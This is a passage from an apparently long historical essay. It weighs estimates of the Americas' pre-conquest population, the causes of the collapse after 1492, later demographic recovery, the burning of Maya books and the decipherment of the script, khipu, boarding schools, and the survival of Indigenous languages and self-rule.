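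Central Mexico shows why estimates of the starting population differ so much. Tribute records begin in the late 1540s, and the first comprehensive census dates from 1568, almost fifty years and several epidemics after Cortés landed. Woodrow Borah and Sherburne Cook worked back from tribute to a pre-conquest population of about 25 million. They had to estimate how many people were exempt from tribute, how much each household paid, the size of households, and the money value of the goods. In 1980 Zambardino reviewed the uncertainties and concluded that the population could have been anywhere from 2.2 to 28 million. Modest uncertainty at each step can produce a range that wide, because if the highest plausible value at each of four steps is 1.9 times the lowest, the highest final estimate is 13 times the lowest.

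For Hispaniola, the island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic now share, published estimates of the population in 1492 range from 60,000 to 8 million. Most go back to the friar Bartolomé de las Casas, who was campaigning against Spanish cruelty and gave a figure of 4 million. Cook and Borah arrived at 8 million by using a disputed tribute count from 1496 and assuming that the population had fallen along a logarithmic curve since 1492. The historian David Henige objected to the count, the curve, and their ratio of workers to everyone else. His objections are good, because a steep curve fitted to doubtful early figures can yield almost any number for 1492.

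Ángel Rosenblat, the most persistent advocate of low estimates, put the hemisphere's population before the conquest at 13.4 million. He did not deny that the conquest was a disaster, but he thought the population had fallen by only about 2.5 million by 1570. He rightly distrusted the round numbers reported by soldiers and friars, but he mistakenly treated early censuses as a fair guide to pre-conquest numbers, even though officials took them after some of the worst epidemics. In *The Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples of the Americas, 1492-1650*, the geographer Linda Newson (1993) judged that most researchers now find totals as low as his untenable, and that few accept Henry Dobyns's 1966 estimate of 90 to 112 million. She preferred William Denevan's estimate of 54 million because it rests on many regional studies rather than a projection from one region to two continents.

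### Ancient DNA from the Caribbean

Ancient DNA provides newer evidence that does not depend on Spanish officials. Fernandes, Sirak and colleagues (2020), in *A genetic history of the pre-contact Caribbean*, analysed DNA from 174 people who lived in the Caribbean and Venezuela, nearly all of them before Columbus. In a small population, two random people are likely to have a recent ancestor in common, and therefore to share long identical stretches of DNA. The team used the stretches that men on Hispaniola and Puerto Rico shared on their X chromosomes to calculate an effective population size of 3,082 for the two islands together (95% confidence interval 1,530 to 8,150). Effective size is the size of an idealized, randomly mating population with the same amount of sharing. Real populations are usually three to ten times larger, which gives about 9,000 to 31,000 people, or 81,500 if the upper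 confidence limit is multiplied by ten.

This is strong evidence against Las Casas's figure of millions, and it casts doubt on the figures of hundreds of thousands in many history books. A second technique, described in *Haplotype-based inference of recent effective population size in modern and ancient DNA*, gives roughly the same small numbers for sites in the south-eastern Dominican Republic.

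But the central genetic estimate, 31,000 people on Hispaniola and Puerto Rico together in 1492, is hard to reconcile with Spanish counts. Officials recorded 60,000 Indigenous people on Hispaniola alone in 1508 and, in an incomplete count, 26,189 in 1514. If the estimate were right, the 1508 count would be impossible, and the 1514 count would imply a much smaller collapse than witnesses described. Either the counts were badly wrong, perhaps because they included captives from other islands, or the true population was near or above the top of the genetic range. The genetic estimate also averages over about twenty generations, so it would understate a population that had grown quickly just before 1492.

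In *The Myth of Millions*, the historian Kevin Jon Fernlund treats the matter as settled. He puts Hispaniola's population at about thirty thousand and argues that this vindicates scholars who favor low population estimates generally. His figure is more exact than the evidence allows, and it would not support low estimates everywhere, because small Caribbean villages are a poor guide to the cities of central Mexico.

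### What killed so many

In Mexico, measles followed the smallpox of 1520 within about a decade. In 1545 an illness broke out that Nahuatl speakers called cocoliztli, or pestilence, and it returned in 1576. Its cause was unknown until 2018, when Åshild Vågene and colleagues reported DNA from a *Salmonella* bacterium that causes enteric fever in the teeth of people buried in Oaxaca during the first outbreak. Other pathogens may also have been involved. Koch and colleagues list a death rate of 80% for 1545–48, which is probably too high. By their figures, smallpox had already killed between 30% and 50%, so the two epidemics alone would account for the population's entire fall from 20 million to the 2.7 million of the 1568 census, without any deaths from measles, war or forced labour.

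No single epidemic had to kill most of the population to cause the collapse. Koch and colleagues point out that at least eight major diseases arrived, and that if each killed 30% of the people still alive, about 95% of the population would be gone. The result depends heavily on births, because this calculation assumes that the population never grew between epidemics. If the survivors had increased by 1% a year over the 108 years from 1492 to 1600, about 17% of the original population would have been left instead of 6%. At 2% a year, nearly half would have been left. A fall from 60.5 to 6.1 million in 108 years averages 2.1% a year, a rate that halves a population every 33 years.

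Births fell after the conquest. In Huánuco, in the Peruvian highlands, the average family shrank from about six people before the conquest to 2.5 in 1560, according to research that Newson cites. On Hispaniola in 1514, only 1,600 of the 26,189 people counted were children, about 6%, whereas one would expect a third or more in a healthy farming population of the time. *Child Population of Indians in Hispaniola (c.1514)* (2025), a blog post that takes its figure from the historian Luis Arranz Márquez, warns that many islanders escaped the count. Parents may have hidden their children, or the children may have died.

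Newson describes how survivors came to raise fewer children. Epidemics killed young adults as well as infants, so many survivors spent years looking for a new partner, and in a small community they might not find one. Hunger and stress can stop women from ovulating. Documents from the period also mention couples avoiding sex and a rise in abortion and infanticide.

Forced labour made the collapse worse, chiefly by separating families. Under the encomienda, the Crown granted a Spaniard the right to take tribute and labour from a given group of Indigenous people. Later, in the Andes, a rotating draft called the mita sent about 13,500 men a year to the silver mines of Potosí, some from hundreds of miles away. Accidents there killed several hundred workers a year. Newson thinks men fleeing the draft did more damage to the population than the mines themselves. She compares the mines with the textile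 workshops of Ecuador, where conditions were also appalling, but people worked in their own communities, could still live with their families and tend their fields, and survived in greater numbers.

The demographer Massimo Livi Bacci (2003), in *Las múltiples causas de la catástrofe*, tried to work out how much food the colonists took. He supposed that in 1502 there were 3,000 Spaniards on Hispaniola among 150,000 islanders, and that each Spaniard consumed as much as three islanders. The islanders grew only what they needed, so 9,000 of them had to farm for the Spaniards. Another 12,000 men dug for gold, and 12,000 more farmers fed the miners. Livi Bacci added up what all these groups ate and divided it by the needs of everyone else:

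(9,000 + 9,000 + 12,000 + 12,000) ÷ (150,000 − 33,000) = 36%

This overstates the loss, because the supporting farmers grew food too. The 138,000 islanders outside the mines would have grown 138,000 rations. The Spaniards, the miners and the supporting farmers would have eaten 42,000 of them, leaving 96,000 for the other 117,000 people, a cut of 18%. People who stored no surplus could hardly have endured even that for long.

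In Livi Bacci's model, which he offers only as a theoretical illustration, ten times as many islanders would mean a cut of only 3%. For Mexico in 1570, with 20,000 colonists among 3.3 million Indigenous people, the cut is less than 4% even if Mexican farmers produced no surplus. So the higher the estimate of Hispaniola's population in 1492, the less the colonists' demands can explain its collapse and the more disease must explain. Fernlund combines a very low count with the conclusion that disease was the main killer, but on Livi Bacci's reasoning, a low count makes forced labour and confiscated food more important.

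### Germs or colonial rule

The essay collection *Beyond Germs* (2015), edited by Catherine Cameron, Paul Kelton and Alan Swedlund, argues that colonial conditions turned epidemics into population collapse. It rejects the idea that Indigenous Americans died simply because they had no previous exposure to the germs. A population that loses a third of its people to a new disease normally recovers, as Europe's did after the Black Death. In the North American cases the book discusses, slave raids, war, hunger and the loss of land spread infection, killed people who might otherwise have survived, and prevented the survivors from raising enough children for the population to recover. Kelton traces the first great smallpox epidemic in what is now the south-eastern United States, which began in 1696, along the routes of the English trade in Indigenous slaves.

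According to Livi-Bacci (2006), in *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest*, conquerors, officials and missionaries of the time all mentioned disease but also blamed the population collapse on overwork, war and the upheaval of ordinary life.

The usual reply is that disease often spread ahead of settlement and so killed people whom no colonist had yet mistreated. Newson accepts the best-known case, the epidemic that reached the Incas before Pizarro. She says it is disputed whether disease also spread ahead of Europeans in North America and Amazonia, where decades or even centuries could pass before they arrived.

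A 2016 study of the Jemez people of New Mexico, by the archaeologist Matthew Liebmann and his colleagues, is evidence against the reply. Koch and colleagues cite it for a population loss of 87% within a century of first contact in 1541. But Liebmann's team found that the population held up for some eighty years after the first Spaniards passed through, and that the heavy losses began only in the 1620s, when Franciscan missionaries settled among the Jemez.

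Diseases that spread ahead of the Spaniards can explain a terrible first epidemic. They do much less to explain why the population kept falling for a century, and for longer in Peru, since survivors' children were by then acquiring some immunity. *Beyond Germs* explains this long decline better than disease alone does, but it is less convincing where it plays down the first wave. Smallpox would have killed a large share of the people in highland Mexico even under a humane government.

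### The rebound

In Ecuador the population decline may have stopped as early as the 1590s, although officials may simply have become better at registering people. Central Mexico's population reached its low point, between 1 and 1.5 million, in the first half of the seventeenth century. Newson dates the first signs of growth there to the 1620s and 1630s. Peru's population fell from about 9 million to 600,000 by 1620 and did not begin to recover until after 1750.

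DNA from living people confirms the bottleneck in Mexico but does not measure it very well. *The Legacy of Infectious Disease Exposure on the Genomic Diversity*, based on 33 people, finds that effective population size fell from about 94,000 to 4,800, with the lowest value only 200 years ago, long after the census figures had begun to rise. *Ancestry-specific recent effective population size in the Americas* suggests a reason for this late low point. A person's recent ancestors mostly come from one village and the earlier ones from a whole region, so this kind of estimate can shrink towards the present even if the population is not falling.

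By 1800 the recovery was real but small. Fernando Navarro y Noriega, an official in Mexico City, put the Indigenous population of New Spain at about 3.7 million in 1810, which implies growth of roughly 0.6–0.7% a year since the low point. A census of Peru in the 1790s found about 609,000 Indigenous people, hardly more than in 1620, though the two figures cover slightly different territory. Newson stated in an earlier article, *Indian Population Patterns in Colonial Spanish America*, that every group that had met Europeans was still below half its former size when colonial rule ended. This holds for Mexico on the middle and high estimates of its pre-conquest population, but on Rosenblat's estimate of 4.5 million, Mexico had already regained most of its former population.

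A population that fell 90%, from 60.5 million to 6.1 million, would take about 460 years to recover at 0.5% growth a year and about 230 years at 1%. If growth began in 1600, recovery would come around 2060 at the lower rate and around 1830 at the higher. Much of the actual growth came in the twentieth century, when vaccines and antibiotics reduced child deaths.

Whether Indigenous populations have recovered depends on who is counted as Indigenous. The figures below come from national censuses, which mostly rely on people identifying themselves as Indigenous.

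| Country and census | Indigenous people | Share | Who is included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 2020 | 23.2 million | 19% | Aged 3 and over, by self-identification |
| Peru, 2017 | 6.0 million | 26% | Aged 12 and over, by self-identification |
| Bolivia, 2012 | 2.8 million | 41% | Aged 15 and over, by self-identification |
| Guatemala, 2018 | 6.5 million | 44% | Everyone, by self-identification |
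| United States, 2020 | 9.7 million | 3% | Everyone who chose American Indian or Alaska Native, alone or with another race |
| Canada, 2021 | 1.8 million | 5% | First Nations, Métis and Inuit |

The Indigenous populations of these six countries add up to 50 million, which is already within the middle range that Koch and colleagues give for the whole hemisphere in 1492. But the total drops to about 28 million if the count for Mexico is limited to the 7.4 million people who speak an Indigenous language, and the count for the United States to the 3.7 million who chose only American Indian or Alaska Native.

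Census answers about identity can also change much faster than the population itself. The U.S. figure rose by more than 80% in the ten years after 2010, when it was 5.2 million, and births cannot account for that increase. In Bolivia, the share who identified with an Indigenous people fell from 62% in 2001 to 41% in 2012, and no disaster explains the fall. The large peoples of Mexico, Guatemala and the Andes have clearly recovered much of their population, but nobody can say exactly how much, because estimates of their numbers before the conquest and today are so uncertain.

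### The Taíno and the Beothuk

The Taíno, the people Columbus met in the Greater Antilles, had almost disappeared from Spanish records by the middle of the sixteenth century. Fernlund cites a count of 250 Indigenous people on Hispaniola in 1540. Taíno chiefdoms and villages were gone, and colonists were importing enslaved Africans to do the work.

They have living descendants. Fernandes and colleagues estimate that Indigenous ancestry averages about 14% in Puerto Rico, 6% in the Dominican Republic and 4% in Cuba. They also found a previously unknown branch of maternal DNA in both ancient Caribbean skeletons and a living Puerto Rican, so at least some of this ancestry must come from the islands rather than from captives colonists brought from the mainland. Puerto Rico's population of about 3.2 million carries as much Indigenous ancestry in total as 450,000 people of wholly Indigenous descent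 would. That is several times the largest population consistent with the DNA evidence for Puerto Rico and Hispaniola combined before Columbus.

Whether the Taíno survived as a people is harder to say, because that also depends on how their descendants see themselves. Since the late twentieth century, groups in Puerto Rico and elsewhere have organized as Taíno, and some families say they never stopped thinking of themselves that way. Taíno society, with its own communities and leaders, ended in the sixteenth century, but the Taíno left more descendants than many peoples whose names still appear on maps.

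In other regions too, ancestry and membership in an Indigenous people have not always coincided. Tavares, Llamas and Bisso-Machado (2026), in *Continuity and discontinuity in Native American populations*, reviewed 315 studies of mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. In southern Brazil and Uruguay, today's Indigenous groups retain less than 5% of the maternal variation that existed there before contact, though some of the missing lineages seem to survive among their neighbours of mixed ancestry. Other Indigenous communities have kept some old maternal lines. One Maya town in Yucatán shares several with Maya who lived about 1,300 years ago, and Picuris Pueblo in New Mexico shares a rare one with people who lived there about 1,000 years ago.

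The Beothuk of Newfoundland suffered a more complete loss. They probably numbered at most about a thousand when European fishing crews began arriving around 1500. They mostly avoided the newcomers, who gradually occupied the bays and river mouths where the Beothuk caught salmon, seals and seabirds. Confined to the interior, they went hungry, caught tuberculosis, and fought settlers and trappers in a long series of small, deadly clashes. Shanawdithit, the last Beothuk known to the colonists, died of tuberculosis in St John's in 1829. No Beothuk community exists today and nobody speaks the language, but Mi'kmaq tradition holds that some Beothuk married into other peoples, and in 2020 the geneticist Steven Carr reported that some living people have maternal lineages close to those of the Beothuk.

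### Why some peoples came back

Whether a people recovered or ceased to exist depended more on how many survived than on the percentage lost. Central Mexico lost over 90% of its population, by the usual estimates, and still recovered. A 93% loss leaves 1.4 million survivors in a population of 20 million, but only 70 in a population of 1,000.

Small populations are more vulnerable to diseases like measles, which needs a steady supply of people who have not yet had it. Newson cites estimates that measles can persist only in a population of at least 200,000 to 500,000, where it becomes a disease of childhood. In smaller populations it dies out, a generation grows up without immunity, and the next outbreak from outside kills parents along with their children. Central Mexico stayed above the threshold even at its low point, as did Peru, though narrowly. Hispaniola, with 60,000 people in 1508,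 was far below it. The threshold is approximate, since trade could connect several smaller populations, and the Maya of highland Guatemala recovered from numbers that may have been lower.

The kind of rule also mattered. In states that already had nobles, taxes and labour service, Spaniards could take over the existing system and leave much of village life alone. They sent missionaries or slavers to small, mobile groups, whose communities were broken up much more thoroughly. The Crown also wanted to keep its taxpayers alive. In 1542 it banned the enslavement of Indigenous people and limited tribute, partly because the Caribbean had lost so many of its workers. Colonists often ignored these laws, but Newson believes they helped to spare most of the mainland what had happened on the islands. The settlers of Newfoundland, by contrast, wanted only the coast and had no use for the Beothuk as workers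 or taxpayers.

Even so, large numbers and an organized state did not guarantee recovery. The Chibcha of highland Colombia lived in populous chiefdoms, but in the province of Tunja their population fell to about a ninth of its size between 1537 and 1755. This was a smaller loss than on the Mexican plateau, but the Chibcha were still declining when Mexico's population had been growing for a century. Some of the decline was probably due to classification, because their children with Spaniards and Africans counted as mixed.

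Rugged terrain helped some small peoples survive. *Genetic ancestry, admixture, and population structure in rural Dominica* describes how Dominica's steep mountains sheltered people fleeing colonial violence, and more Indigenous lineages survive there than on neighbouring islands. The Kalinago still have their own territory on the island's east coast.

A small people could also improve its chances of survival by changing its customs. Newson recounts the anthropologist Charles Wagley's 1951 comparison of two peoples of Brazil. The Tenetehara had flexible marriage rules and maintained their population. The Tapirapé kept customs that limited family size, which had made sense before the epidemics, and their population dwindled. Only about fifty were left when Wagley wrote, and they could reasonably have been expected to die out, as the Beothuk had. They gave up the limits on children, received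 medical care, and numbered several hundred by the 2010s.

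## What colonial rule destroyed in culture and what survived

The Tapirapé recovered their numbers partly by giving up an old custom, so a people can gain on one measure of recovery while losing on another. Colonial rule damaged cultural continuity, the fourth measure, by destroying some knowledge, abolishing institutions such as temples and schools, and pushing people to change practices they still kept up.

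### The burning of the Maya books

In May 1562 Diego de Landa, who headed the Franciscan order in Yucatán, learned that baptized Maya had been praying to idols for rain and luck in hunting deer, in a cave near the town of Maní. *Acts of Faith*, a 2025 feature in *Archaeology* magazine, reports that by July the friars and their Maya informants had investigated 6,300 people, many under torture, and punished more than 4,500. At least 157 died. On 12 July Landa held a public ceremony of penance, where the accused had to smash their idols, many of them family heirlooms, and throw them on a bonfire. The friars also burned 27 codices, which were folding bark-paper books written in hieroglyphs.

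In *Yucatan Before and After the Conquest*, Landa wrote openly about burning Maya books. He thought they contained only "superstitions and falsehoods of the devil", and he recorded that burning them gave the Maya "great pain".

Workers digging drains in Maní in 2015 found several thousand pieces of incense burners, which archaeologists think are the remains of the idols. Most of the twenty fragments they analysed seem to have come from the ruined city of Mayapán, and two or three from as far as northern Belize. Landa's men may have gathered old idols from ruins to make the heresy look bigger, although trade could have brought the Belizean pieces to the area.

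The first bishop of Yucatán arrived that October, stopped the campaign and overturned the sentences, including those of forced labour, but the burned books could not be recovered. Landa had to defend himself in Spain, but his order declined to discipline him, and he later returned as bishop.

Scholars generally accept four surviving Maya codices. Three reached Europe in the sixteenth century and are now in Dresden, Madrid and Paris. The fourth surfaced in Mexico in the 1960s, and several specialists dismissed it as a fake. Getty's *Ancient or Fake?* describes the tests that showed it was genuine. The codex contains Maya blue, a pigment that no modern laboratory had made until 1966, a year after a collector bought the codex. It dates from between 1021 and 1154, making it the oldest surviving book from the Americas before the Spanish arrived.

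Nobody knows how many other manuscripts there were. A feature in *Archaeology* puts the number destroyed under Spanish rule at more than 100, and a Getty gallery text mentions hundreds if not thousands. In *Last Writing*, Houston, Baines and Cooper distrust the highest figures because friars who boasted of destroying thousands of books had reason to exaggerate.

### How the script died out

The use of Maya writing had been declining for centuries before Landa. When many Maya cities collapsed between about 800 and 900, their scribes stopped carving inscriptions, sometimes suddenly. Piedras Negras put up an ambitious monument in 795, but within a few years it was producing no texts. By the time of the conquest, the full script survived mainly in books. Few people could read these books, partly because they were written in an archaic language that hardly anyone still spoke.

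Disease then killed many of the readers, while the friars burned the books and disrupted the schools where priests had trained. Houston and colleagues think these losses could have ended use of the script within one generation. Only the twenty day signs of the calendar survived. One of them, the sign for "lord", lasted into the nineteenth century, by which time scribes were drawing it with a European crown.

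Some elderly Maya still understood parts of the hieroglyphic script in the early 1600s, according to *Scribal Syncretism in Colonial Yucatan, Reconsidered* (Sullivan, 2020). The Itza kingdom, which stayed independent until 1697, kept hieroglyphic books for longer. Scholars disagree about whether anyone copied the old books into the Roman alphabet while people could still read them.

The anthropologist Victoria Bricker believed that some scribes knew both Maya glyphs and the Latin alphabet, based on the spelling in the Books of Chilam Balam, colonial-era Maya books that include prophecies. Their scribes often doubled a consonant, writing *kinel* (from the phrase for "its day") as *kin nel*, which resembles the way hieroglyphic scribes built up words. But Sullivan found the same doubling in letters that Maya village officials wrote to an American archaeologist in the 1930s, long after anyone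 had used glyphs, so the spelling doesn't show that a scribe knew them. Someone may still have copied a codex, but any old knowledge in the later books could equally have come down by word of mouth.

### What decipherment gave back

Landa also left the best clue to the script he helped destroy. He asked Maya informants to write the Spanish alphabet in glyphs, and they gave him signs for syllables, since their script had no letters. One informant was probably Gaspar Antonio Chi, a noble whom the Franciscans had raised from the age of fifteen. Houston and colleagues suspect Chi did not know the script well.

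According to UNC Libraries, a French priest published Landa's manuscript in 1864, but most specialists still denied that the glyphs recorded sounds. The Soviet scholar Yuri Knorozov showed in the 1950s that they did, using Landa's list of glyphs and Yucatec Maya, a language people had never stopped speaking. In the Dresden codex, two glyphs accompany a picture of a turkey, which is *kutz* in Yucatec. Landa had listed the first as *ku*, so Knorozov read the second as *tzu*, with its last vowel silent. The *tzu* glyph also begins the caption to a picture of a dog, followed by a glyph Landa had listed as *l*. Knorozov read the caption as *tzu-lu*, and *tzul* is an old Yucatec word for dog.

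Archaeology's *Translating Maya History* describes how Tatiana Proskouriakoff worked out in 1960 that the inscriptions at Piedras Negras recorded the reigns of kings. Earlier scholars had seen mostly astronomy in them. She sorted more than forty carved stones into seven series, each beginning with a figure seated in a niche, and found that the dates in each series would fit within one human lifetime.

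By the end of 2021, a German project had catalogued 832 Maya signs and confidently deciphered about half of them. The University of Bonn's *Using Data Processing to Crack Maya Hieroglyphs* (2021) reports that scholars could plausibly read about 60% of known texts. Cultural Survival, an Indigenous rights organization, celebrates that the names, ages and great deeds of ancient Maya individuals are known again, along with something of their personalities. Most of these individuals were rulers, because most surviving texts are royal inscriptions in stone.

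The burned Maya books were a different kind of text from the stone carvings. Friars mentioned books about law, history and planting, though they may have misunderstood what they saw. The four surviving codices deal mainly with ritual, the calendar and astronomy. If the Maya also wrote long histories on bark paper, reading every carved stone perfectly would not recover them.

### Inca cords

The Incas kept the records of their empire on khipu, sets of knotted, often coloured cords. In 1583 a church council in Lima ordered priests to do away with khipu connected with the old religion, although colonial courts had accepted other khipu as evidence. Around a thousand khipu survive.

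In 1912, Leland Locke worked out how knotted cords called khipu record numbers. The position of a group of knots on a cord shows whether it stands for units, tens or hundreds, and an empty space stands for zero. For example, three simple knots near the top, then a gap, then one long knot with five turns represent 305. A substantial minority of khipu do not follow these rules, and some of them may record names or stories.

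In 2018 Manuel Medrano and Gary Urton matched six khipu from Peru's Santa Valley with a Spanish census of 132 taxpayers from the 1670s. They proposed that how each cord was attached to the main one showed which half of the community a taxpayer belonged to. A year earlier, Sabine Hyland had reported that two khipu from the village of Collata contained 95 different combinations of colour, fibre and twist, enough for a script of syllables and words. But these two probably date from the eighteenth century, so their makers may have been imitating Spanish writing.

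Nobody has yet read a whole sentence from a khipu, and no friar left a list matching cords to sounds as Landa did for Maya glyphs. The loss may not be permanent, because one good match between a khipu and a Spanish translation could help scholars read others.

### Temples, priests and schools

The great state institutions disappeared within a few decades of the conquest. The Aztecs trained priests and nobles in schools attached to temples, and the Inca state devoted land and labour to the worship of the sun. These institutions needed buildings, income and new recruits, so the Spaniards could end them without finding every believer. Not all the conquered mourned them, because temple priests had also carried out the human sacrifices that Cempoala complained of to Cortés.

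The friars replaced the old schools with their own. From 1536, a Franciscan college at Tlatelolco, beside Mexico City, taught Latin to the sons of Nahua nobles. Its students later helped the friar Bernardino de Sahagún compile a twelve-book account in Nahuatl of Aztec life. Maya nobles in Yucatán also learned Latin, and some were soon teaching Spanish children, as Aldana notes in *Vowel Disharmony, Mayan Hieroglyphic Writing, and Indigenous Education*.

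In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, governments in Canada and the United States used boarding schools to separate Indigenous children from their families and cultures. Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission concluded in 2015 that at least 150,000 children had attended residential schools, and it called the policy cultural genocide. The commission confirmed about 3,200 deaths, and Canada's national register has since grown to more than 4,100. For nearly a third of the deaths the commission counted, neither the school nor the government had recorded the child's name.

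In 2024 the U.S. Department of the Interior identified 417 federal boarding schools that operated between 1819 and 1969. It confirmed at least 973 deaths and the names of 18,624 pupils, and said the true figures were higher. The National Native American Boarding School Healing Coalition, an advocacy group, puts attendance at more than 60,000 in 1925 alone, so the list of names must be far from complete.

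Staff commonly punished pupils for speaking their own languages, and many former pupils did not pass those languages on. A language that had survived centuries of colonial rule could therefore disappear from a family in two generations. The effect was similar to that of closing the Maya priestly schools, but families lost everyday language as well as specialist knowledge.

### What people kept by changing it

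Friars taught the alphabet to Nahua boys to spread Christianity. By the mid-sixteenth century, Nahua notaries were also using it to write annals, wills, land sales and lawsuits in Nahuatl. Historians made little use of these papers until the 1970s, when, as Dyck explains, James Lockhart's work on Nahuatl led many others to them. Some of the papers come from town councils, such as Tlaxcala's council of nobles, which kept its minutes in Nahuatl. In 1553 it complained that commoners were neglecting their maize because they were making so much money from cochineal, a red dye.

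In a chapter of Huber and Schwaller's *Beyond Cortés and Montezuma* (2025), the historian Stephanie Wood finds little sign in such texts that Nahuas thought of themselves as a conquered people. This is good evidence of cultural confidence but weaker evidence that Spanish rule was light, because people asking the king for favours had good reason to present themselves as his allies.

Some went further and rewrote the past. In the same book, Robert Haskett writes about Don Zacarías de Santiago, a Tlaxcalan noble who visited Philip II in 1584 and obtained a coat of arms. Later documents from several communities described him as a conquistador who had welcomed Cortés in 1519. The story was false, but it was useful to those communities when colonial rules about land were changing.

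Painted histories and maps fared much better in central Mexico than the Maya codices did in Yucatán. Spanish courts accepted them as evidence, so communities kept making, and even forging, them into the eighteenth century. Houston and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Speakers of many languages could follow Mexican picture-writing, while Maya glyphs were closely tied to one language. Spanish officials also had a use for records of family trees and boundaries, but not for books about gods and lucky days.

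Religion also changed form. The Maya whom Landa accused of worshipping idols included choirmasters and sacristans serving in Catholic churches. Across New Spain, people fitted older practices into the worship of saints. Dyck writes that recent historians have come to reject the phrase "spiritual conquest" for this reason.

Diviners in highland Guatemala have kept the 260-day ritual calendar in use, and others are returning to it. Religion News Service's *Surviving persecution and a civil war, Maya spirituality finds new footing* (2023) describes a Kaqchikel Maya man from Guatemala City who did not know his birth sign in that calendar until a Jesuit priest explained it to him. His daughter later wore traditional Maya dress to her First Communion.

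### Who speaks the languages now

Millions of people still speak the largest Indigenous languages. The figures below come from national censuses, except the Guaraní figure, which comes from a household survey.

| Language | Speakers | Country and year |
|---|---|---|
| Quechua | 3.8 million | Peru, 2017 |
| Guaraní | about 4 million who use it at home | Paraguay, 2022 |
| Nahuatl | 1.65 million | Mexico, 2020 |
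| Yucatec Maya | 775,000 | Mexico, 2020 |
| Tseltal and Tsotsil (Mayan) | 1.14 million together | Mexico, 2020 |
| Q'eqchi' and K'iche' (Mayan) | 2.2 million together | Guatemala, 2018 |

Estimates of the number of Quechua speakers in all countries usually fall between 7 and 10 million. About six million people speak a Mayan language, and *Mayan Epigraphy*, an encyclopedia article, counts roughly thirty such languages.

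About two thirds of Paraguayans speak Guaraní at home, although only about 140,000 people in the country identify as Indigenous. This is unusual, but it shows that a language can flourish among people who do not consider themselves part of the people it came from. The Taíno, by contrast, left many descendants but no community that still speaks their language.

Indigenous languages can also be in decline even when they have many speakers. Mexico had more speakers of Indigenous languages in 2020 than in 2010, but their share of the population fell from 6.6% to 6.1%. K'iche' has about a million speakers, but the artist Wilmer Aram Ajú, aged 31, says in Global Voices' *K’iche’ Maya glyphs to reconnect art and language* (2025) that his generation is the last in his community to speak it. He teaches children Maya hieroglyphs to interest them in the language.

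Smaller languages are in much more danger. UNESCO's *World Atlas of Languages* lists about 8,300 languages, about 7,000 of them still in use, and the United Nations has estimated that around 40% of living languages are at risk. Colonial rule is only one of the causes. Linguists usually estimate that people north of Mexico spoke about 300 languages when Europeans arrived. Perhaps half of these still have speakers, many of whom are elderly. Canada's 2021 census counted 237,420 Indigenous people who could hold a conversation in an Indigenous language, 4% fewer than in 2016.

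A language can come back even after its last speaker has died. The Wampanoag language of Massachusetts lost its last fluent speakers in the nineteenth century, and Jessie Little Doe Baird began working to revive it in 1993. She studied linguistics and drew on deeds, letters and wills that Wampanoag people had written in the Roman alphabet, as well as a Bible translation that missionaries had printed in 1663. Related languages helped her fill the gaps. Her daughter became the first native speaker in more than a century, and the tribe now teaches the language to children. The revived language probably differs from the old one in ways that nobody can check, and it still has very few speakers.

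### Whether a changed culture has survived

Many historians of the Nahuas and the Maya think a culture survives if its own people carry it on, however much they change it. On this view, a will in alphabetic Nahuatl belongs to Nahua culture as fully as a painted book does. The opposing view is that whatever the conquerors chose to erase is gone for good and the rest survives because they allowed it. The historian John Chuchiak comes close to this in a feature in Archaeology, where he calls the burning at Maní a watershed and says controlling people's beliefs gives "true control".

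The Maya script is hard to classify as either destroyed or surviving. Landa and his successors largely succeeded in erasing it, but Maya people are writing in it again. Matsumoto (2015), in *La estela de Iximche' en el contexto de la revitalización lingüística*, studied a modern stone monument with a hieroglyphic text at Iximche', the old Kaqchikel capital in Guatemala. Matsumoto argues that people who revive a dormant language or script adapt it to their own time rather than recover the original. Modern Hebrew, for example, took on features of the European languages its revivers grew up speaking.

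The Maya script was therefore recoverable, though the contents of the burned books are almost certainly lost. Its return does not show a people carrying on its own culture through change, because the chain of teachers broke. For more than two centuries nobody could read the glyphs, and the Maya who write them now depend on the work of foreign scholars.

The survival of the Maya ritual calendar fits the pessimistic view less well. Landa marvelled at how easily the Maya reckoned with its thirteen numbers and twenty day signs, but he wanted to end the worship that went with it. The calendar survived because diviners in many villages could learn the count from one another without books, whereas the full script depended on a few trained readers. As with populations, survival seems to have depended heavily on how many people were left to pass the knowledge on.

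The weakness of the more generous view is that it can count almost anything as survival. The English-speaking grandchildren of boarding-school pupils are also carrying on a changed culture, but governments forced much of that change on them. It matters who chose the change. The Nahua notaries who took up the alphabet had some choice, though they worked under rulers they had not accepted. Maya leaders in Guatemala had more when they adopted a standard alphabet for their languages in the 1980s. Matsumoto notes that they asked foreign linguists for advice but made the decisions themselves.

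## Which peoples kept, regained or never regained self-rule

Premise 3 is that most colonial rule has ended. A better test of this than a list of former colonies is who governs each conquered people now. The list seems to confirm the premise, but it only gives the date when each empire left. For Guatemala that date was 1821, yet in the 1980s the Guatemalan government's army was killing tens of thousands of Maya civilians. Maya leaders chose a standard alphabet for their languages in that decade, but they had no control over the soldiers in their villages.

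### The myth of completion

Some peoples kept self-rule for centuries after Cortés and Pizarro. Restall's "myth of completion" is the belief that Spain finished conquering the Americas within a few years. Conquistadors encouraged that belief because the Crown rewarded completed conquests. *Spanish Conquest Never Complete* (Far Outliers, 2012), an extract from Restall's work, lists peoples who were still fighting much later. The Seminole were at war with the Spaniards when the United States took over Florida. The Charrúa of Uruguay held out until the 1830s, when the president of the new republic organized their massacre. Argentine soldiers were still killing unconquered peoples with machine guns in the early twentieth century.

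Restall also thinks the conquest was incomplete in places that Spain did rule, and could never be complete while Indigenous communities existed there. Most Indigenous people in those places went on living in their own towns under their own elders, because the colonists were mainly artisans and professionals who needed others to grow their food. Calling this incomplete conquest stretches the term too far, because the towns were still under a form of subjugation, though a milder one than slavery. A Nahua town could choose its officers and take a Spaniard to court, but it could not refuse tribute, send the friars away or remove its Spanish rulers.

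The Inca state at Vilcabamba lasted 35 years, from 1537 to 1572, with its own emperor, army and religion. In 1566 the emperor Titu Cusi made a treaty with the Spaniards, becoming a vassal of their king in return for being left in place. The treaty held until a new viceroy, Francisco de Toledo, sent an army into the mountains. His men caught the last emperor, Túpac Amaru, after a long pursuit and executed him in Cuzco.

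The Itza Maya stayed independent for much longer. Their capital stood on an island in a lake in what is now northern Guatemala, deep in forest and far from any Spanish town. Cortés passed through their kingdom in 1525, but the Spanish did not conquer it until 1697, when Martín de Ursúa, the governor of Yucatán, built a gunboat on the lake shore and took the island in a morning.

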